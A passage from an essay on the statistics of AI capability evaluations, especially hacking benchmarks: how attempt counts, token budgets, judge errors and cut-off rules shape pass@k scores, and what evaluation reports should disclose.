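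Solving a test challenge is still different from attacking a live system. Irregular acknowledges that active defences and monitoring affect both the chance of success and its cost. This difference also matters for more capable models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation with OpenAI, the model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts at ten multi-stage attack scenarios and solved nine of them at least once, but Irregular observed no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

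Whether $965 is cheap depends on what a success is worth to the attacker. Let C be the cost of an attempt, V the value of a success and L the loss from a failure, such as the risk of arrest or the loss of a carefully prepared operation. An attempt pays off on average only if

p > (C + L) / (V + L)

At C = $40 and V = $10,000, an attacker who loses nothing by failing needs a success rate of at least 0.4 percent. If each failure loses the attacker $10,000, the minimum rises to about 50 percent. A success rate of 4.16 percent is therefore more than enough for the first attacker but far too low for the second. Irregular makes the same distinction in words and warns against using cost where failure has serious consequences.

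The cost also varies between actors and over time. Irregular notes that a sophisticated group may have better tools and pay less per attempt than the evaluator, while a novice who can't reproduce the test setup may pay more. It recommends a safety margin for attackers with better methods. Prices also fall. In Irregular's hypothetical example, a success that costs $500 today costs $50 a year later. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. If the cost of the network challenge halved every four months, it would fall from $965 to about $120 in a year. Irregular suggests repeating evaluations regularly or reporting token counts, which readers can convert at current prices.

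### How long each attempt should run

The cost per success depends partly on how long evaluators let each attempt run. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs were much cheaper than average because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 iterations. If every success came by the time a run had cost $7.15, stopping all runs at that point would reduce the expected cost per success from $965 to about $170. But a lower limit can cut off attempts that would have succeeded later.

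UK AISI and Irregular studied this trade-off in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. Each organisation tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than usual. Both also used software that condensed the earlier parts of a run so the model could keep working without exceeding its context window.

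Newer models gained more from the larger token budgets than older ones. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million could have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities. AISI's average success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size required more additional tokens than the last.

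The cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. A hypothetical task shows why:

| Maximum spending per attempt | Success rate | Approximate cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| $5 | 2% | $250 |
| $10 | 5% | $200 |
| $20 | 7% | $286 |
| $40 | 8% | $500 |

(The costs are slightly too high because successful attempts stop early.)

With a $1 limit, almost every attempt ends before the model has made enough progress. Raising the limit from $10 to $20 adds successes, but each additional success costs nearly $500, compared with $200 for a success from fresh $10 attempts. In many of the runs still going after $10 has been spent, the model has made an error it can't recover from or is following an approach that won't work. An actor who can retry should therefore abandon an attempt once starting again offers a better chance of success for the same money.

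AISI suggests using the lowest point of this curve to choose a budget. That works for estimating what an attack would cost, but the budget can be too small for the hardest tasks. When evaluators combine many tasks in one curve, the easier ones supply most of the successes and largely determine where the lowest point falls. If the resulting limit is 10 million tokens, a task that needs 30 million will go unsolved in every attempt. AISI also says the samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the position of the lowest point is uncertain. The study covers only hacking tasks, and it couldn't fully separate the models' abilities from the effect of the agent software.

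### Few long attempts or many short ones

AISI illustrates why the token budget matters with a model whose success rate might rise from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million. An actor with 50 million tokens could instead make 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. If each short attempt had a 5 percent chance on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one long attempt. But if the short attempts always solved the same 5 percent of tasks and no others, the long attempt would be better.

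McFadyen and colleagues compared the two strategies on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They took a fixed total number of tokens and calculated the score if a model spent it all on one run or divided it among two, five or ten independent runs. The following scores are averages over six models:

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
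|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

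Short runs had a large advantage on the first two benchmarks, which require an answer but no work in a computer environment. On the other three, they did better only near the maximum budget, when even a tenth of the tokens was enough for substantial progress. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten runs than with one, although that result comes from only 12 problems.

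Like all pass@k scores, these show what a user could achieve only if someone can identify the successful run. This is especially hard in the medical conversations, where short runs helped most, because users have no automatic test for the best answer. Software tasks can be checked with tests, but short runs helped much less there.

The comparison may also underestimate short attempts, because McFadyen and colleagues reused longer runs and counted only what the model had achieved by an earlier cut-off. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget in advance, as a person would plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. The size of this effect is unclear.

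For a long attack, the token limit must be high enough for an attempt to finish. AISI's post *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators should therefore first raise the limit until longer runs stop producing new solutions, then spend the rest of the budget on repeated attempts. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10, so a hundred attempts at one task would cost about $1,000, and a hundred at each of 50 tasks about $50,000. If that is too expensive, evaluators can reserve the repeated long runs for the tasks where an attacker who can retry could do the most harm.

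## What should a report state, and what do current reports state?

To interpret a pass@k score, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model made, how long each could run and what counted as a success. Under official guidance from 2026, evaluators should disclose most of this but can choose the numbers themselves, and their choices differ widely.

### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

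In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement because accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones. If the failures are consistent, developers could fix them one by one.

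The researchers use five runs per task in their own work. That is enough to show inconsistency on a task the model solves half the time, since the five results will be mixed 94 percent of the time. Five runs are far too few to detect rare abilities, because a model with a 1 percent success rate will fail all five 95 percent of the time, and the task will look like one it can never solve.

A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers error bars. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were selected for the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the difference in their generalized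 accuracy is not significant. NIST lets evaluators choose which accuracy to report but wants them to state their choice.

NIST also demonstrates a regression method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gave narrower intervals than simple averaging when applied to 22 models and three benchmarks. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on both a set of reasoning problems about tables of penguins and a set about formal fallacies. Compared with the fallacy problems, the models answered each penguin problem more consistently, but their results varied more between problems. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and tasks without a single success provide little data for checking those assumptions.

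*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators run several trials per item and record how many. Evaluators should state how they combined the trials, because pass@k, a majority vote and an average measure different things. They should also report standard errors or intervals, check automated judges against human verdicts, keep full logs and search those logs for cheating.

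Two of its recommendations apply directly to cut-off rules. The first is preregistration, which means writing and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before testing the model. An evaluator who does this can't choose the required number of successes after seeing the results. The second is to develop prompts and settings on separate tasks from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. With a small benchmark, this split leaves few tasks for the final test. A set of 40 would leave about ten, and a model that solved none of them could still solve up to 26 percent of similar tasks.

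The document's scope excludes interpreting results and evaluating agents, although the Network notes that many of the document's practices also apply to agents. Hacking exercises, where a rare success can matter most, are usually agent evaluations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader requirement. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. When successes are rare, another evaluator can reproduce the procedure and get a result that is statistically compatible with the first. Reproducibility can't require the second evaluation to solve the same tasks, since a new batch of attempts may easily contain no success.

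The Network sets no minimum number of attempts or successes, and according to the Princeton researchers, NIST's draft treats the number of trials as an optional parameter. A universal minimum would be hard to justify, since the number of attempts needed depends on how low a success rate the evaluator wants to rule out. It would be more useful to require evaluators to state the smallest success rate their design would probably detect. Readers could then compare that rate with the one that would matter for the risk in question.

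### How many attempts evaluators have used

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, listed the number of attempts in earlier hacking evaluations. The last column below gives the chance that a task with a success rate of 3 percent would produce at least one success:

| Evaluation | Attempts, k | Chance of at least one success at p = 3% |
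|---|---|---|
| Cybench benchmark | 3 | 8.7% |
| NYU CTF benchmark | 5 | 14.1% |
| UK and US government institutes, OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 26.3% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 30.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 59.9% |

So the same ability could look absent in one report and present in another. OpenAI estimated its pass@12 from 16 attempts per task, so one success was enough for a high score on a task.

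These evaluations date from 2024 and 2025, but practice in 2026 is no more uniform. McFadyen and colleagues require two successes in five runs. Irregular reports success rates for its two example challenges but not the number of runs.

Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for attacks in which earlier failures leave a trace, such as guessing passwords on a login page that locks the account after several wrong ones. A developer that reports only pass@30 leaves out the score readers need for such attacks. The developer can report pass@1 too without running more attempts, because the same attempts supply both scores.

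The score also depends on how much work went into the agent. With only eight hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, Wei and colleagues improved an agent's performance on InterCode CTF, a set of beginners' hacking tasks, by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point. They had no help from outside experts or stronger models. A low score from an agent that nobody tried to improve is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve, and a report should describe what the evaluators tried.

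### Effort and the score

A second attempt can change a score by more than the difference between two leading models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an early test, run before the benchmark's 2026 correction, on 48 research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13 percent, through its web app. It also solved six through Epoch AI's usual test software, but not all the same ones. Together the two runs solved eight, or 17 percent. Across all runs of every model up to that point, the total was nine, or 19 percent.

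In a single run, GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, which Epoch AI notes is not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro's second run added two problems, twice the margin between the models. If a table counted both of GPT-5 Pro's runs but only one of Deep Think's, the ranking would partly reflect the number of runs each model had.

Epoch AI calls the 17 percent a pass@2, but the two runs used different software, and Epoch AI graded the web answers by hand. The usual pass@k formula assumes that every attempt uses the same setup, so the figure is better described as the share of problems solved in either of two setups. The 19 percent isn't a pass@k score for any k, because it combines different models and an unstated number of attempts. It is useful as the share of problems that at least one model has solved, but it doesn't measure any single model's performance.

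### Several scores from the same attempts

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, provide a good example of fuller reporting. Their benchmark has 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. Nine models each made eight attempts per task, with a limit of 5 million tokens and 500 steps. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion on a list written by accountants. These are the results for five of the models, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

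| Score | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 9.5% (6.0–13.4) | 8.4% (5.2–12.1) | 7.7% (4.9–11.0) | 4.1% (2.1–6.6) | 4.1% (2.3–6.0) |
| Pass@8 | 20.1% (13.9–26.6) | 17.9% (12.2–24.2) | 21.5% (15.3–28.1) | 13.7% (8.6–19.5) | 13.8% (8.8–19.4) |
| Pass^8 | 1.9% (0.0–4.4) | 2.6% (0.6–5.2) | 1.9% (0.0–4.4) | 0.7% (0.0–2.0) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |

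A different model leads on each score. The scores show that the best models complete about a fifth of the tasks at least once in eight attempts but almost none of them in all eight. The intervals show that the ranking is uncertain, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads on pass^8 by only about one task.

Benchek and colleagues also compare the two models directly at pass@8. Muse Spark solved 18 tasks at least once that Claude Fable never solved, and Claude Fable solved 16 that Muse Spark never solved. A split of 18 to 16 would be expected from two equally good models. These paired counts are more informative than two separate intervals, and any evaluator who has tested two models on the same tasks can report them.

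The intervals come from a bootstrap over the 160 tasks. Grok has no pass^8 successes, so every resample gives 0 percent and its interval has no width. Four other models have the same interval. A Clopper–Pearson interval for no successes in 160 tasks would run from 0 to 2.3 percent, which includes Claude Fable's 1.9 percent.

The bootstrap also treats the tasks as independent, although each company supplies 16 tasks that share many files. If results within a company had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors should be about 1.6 times as large. Resampling whole companies instead of single tasks would account for this, but ten companies are a small sample.

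Errors by the judge affect the scores too. Benchek and colleagues compared their automated judge with the majority verdict of three experts on 1,687 criteria. The judge wrongly accepted 28 of the 867 criteria that the answers had not met and wrongly rejected 21 of the 820 that they had. These error rates are only about 3 percent, but they can add up because a typical task has ten criteria and the judge must accept all of them. If its errors are independent, a flawless answer passes only 77 percent of the time, and a model that gave eight flawless answers in a row would get credit for all eight only 13 percent of the time. If the judge instead made the same mistakes on every attempt, the model would get credit for all eight 77 percent of the time.

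Correcting Claude Fable's average success rate for wrongly rejected answers would raise it only from 9.5 to about 12 percent, so the judge's errors can't explain why the models do so badly overall. But wrong rejections may make pass^8 noticeably too low. False acceptances raise pass@8. An answer that misses exactly one of ten criteria would pass about 2.6 percent of the time, so eight such answers would have a 19 percent chance of producing a false solve.

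Benchek and colleagues report that experts rejected about 8 percent of the criteria the judge had accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 1.6 percent for Claude Fable and 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They expect the judge's errors to have little effect on the ranking because they consider them small and uniform across models. These rates suggest that the errors are not uniform, and the difference could affect the order because GPT-5.6 Sol leads on pass^8 by only about one task.

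The rule is that failed runs count as zero if the model caused the failure and are excluded if the cause was external, such as a fault at the provider. Excluding runs can reduce the number of tasks behind a score. For example, Claude Opus's pass^8 of 0.7 percent can't be one task in 160, which would round to 0.6 percent. If it represents one task, the score is based on at most 153 tasks. A report should therefore print the number of tasks next to each score.

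Benchek and colleagues also varied the budget and measured the average share of criteria met. At $1 per task, Claude Fable scored 11.8 percent and Muse Spark 47.2 percent. At $50, Claude Fable led with 55.2 percent, while Muse Spark had gained less than 5 points. Publishing either comparison without its budget would mislead readers about which model is better.

### What to report

The most useful single addition to most reports would be a file listing n and c for every task. From those two numbers, readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n, apply a stricter or looser cut-off, and work out their own intervals. They can't recover the other details from the counts, so the report has to state them:

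| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Attempts per task, n | No successes in 10 attempts still allows a success rate of 26%; in 1,000 attempts, only 0.3%. |
| Successes per task, c | An average doesn't show whether a model solves a few tasks every time or many tasks occasionally. |
| The k of each score, and why | The right k depends on how often a user or attacker could try and whether they could recognise a success. |
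| Budget and setup for each attempt | Limits on tokens, steps or cost can reverse a ranking. The model version, provider, prompt, tools and temperature can also change p. |
| Scorer, false-success rate f and false failures | If f is 0.5%, a model without the ability will "solve" a task in 100 attempts 39% of the time. If the scorer rejects every correct answer, failures show nothing. |
| Cut-off, with the date it was fixed | An evaluator who chooses it afterwards can move borderline tasks to whichever side she prefers. |
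| Intervals, with method and scope | An interval for these tasks can be much narrower than one for similar tasks, and some methods give no width after zero successes. |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first success makes a success rate of 1% look like 4.7% on average. |
| Excluded attempts and tasks | Removing 10 failed tasks from 100 raises a score from 45% to 50%, even if there were good reasons to remove them. |
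| Forecasts, apart from direct estimates | A score for more attempts than anyone made depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. |

The item about excluded tasks applies to Wei and colleagues, who removed ten tasks from InterCode CTF because they were unsolvable. The removal was reasonable, but a reader would need to know about it when comparing their score with one based on all 100 tasks.

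Singh and Singh recommend separating direct estimates, ranges compatible with the data, and forecasts from a statistical model. An evaluator who adds a forecast should name the model and show how well it predicted attempts left out of the fit. They also warn that the usual analysis doesn't apply if evaluators gave some tasks more attempts because of earlier results. The report then has to explain how the evaluators allocated the attempts.

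### A worked example

In an invented example, evaluators test a model on 40 hacking tasks. They expect a realistic attacker to have about ten tries, so their main score is pass@10, but they make 100 attempts per task to measure low success rates more precisely.

The evaluators first have to choose how many successes in 100 attempts count as a solve. They repair the vulnerability in a copy of each of the 40 tasks, leave the flag in place and run the model 20 times on every copy. The scorer accepts none of these 800 attempts, so the average false-success rate f is at most 0.37 percent with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model without the ability would get two or more successes in 100 attempts 5.4 percent of the time and three or more 0.6 percent of the time. The evaluators therefore require at least three successes and record this before the main test. If f is the same for every task,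 they should expect at most 0.3 false solves among the 40 tasks.

The main test gives these results:

| Successes in 100 attempts | Number of tasks | Estimated pass@10 for each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 6 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 67.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 19.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 10.0% |
| 0 | 15 | 0% |

A report could give any of four headline figures for the same 4,000 attempts: an average success rate of 16.8 percent, a pass@10 of 38.1 percent, a 45 percent share of tasks reaching the cut-off, or a pass@100 of 62.5 percent. Seven tasks had only one or two successes each, nine in total, and they contribute 17.5 points to pass@100 but only 2.2 points to pass@10.

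The width of the interval also depends on which tasks it is meant to cover. An interval for the average success rate on these 40 tasks only has to account for chance variation between attempts, and it runs from 16.0 to 17.5 percent. An interval for similar tasks must also account for differences between tasks, which widens it to 8 to 26 percent.

For the 15 tasks without a success, correcting for selection raises the upper bound on the success rate from 3 percent to ln(40/0.05)/100, or 6.7 percent. A model with a 6.7 percent success rate on a task would have about an even chance of solving it in ten attempts, although the estimated pass@10 is zero.

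The evaluators could then summarise the test as follows:

> The model made 100 independent attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, with a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt and an average cost of $9. The evaluators chose the prompt and tools on 12 other tasks. Before the main test, they fixed the number of attempts and decided to count a task as solved after three successes. The scorer accepted the reference solution to every task. It accepted none of 800 control attempts on repaired copies of the tasks, so its average false-success rate is below 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. The model solved 18 tasks. It succeeded once or twice on seven more, which don't count as solved. Reviewers read the transcripts of all nine of those successes and confirmed a genuine attack on six of the seven tasks, so the model can complete at least six of them occasionally. It never succeeded on the remaining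 15. With 95 percent confidence, its success rate on each of those is at most 6.7 percent per attempt, a rate that would still give it about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The average success rate across all 40 tasks was 16.8 percent (95 percent interval 16.0 to 17.5 for these tasks, 8 to 26 for similar tasks). Pass@10, which represents an attacker with ten tries, was 38 percent (25 to 52 for similar tasks). The token limit ended 212 attempts, which count as failures. Of these, 150 were on the 15 tasks without a success, so a higher limit might change some of those results. The evaluators replaced 23 attempts in which the test machine failed before the model had acted. They make no forecast beyond 100 attempts. Without further assumptions, pass@1,000 for similar tasks could be anywhere from 46 to almost 100 percent. An accompanying file gives the number of attempts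 and successes for every task.
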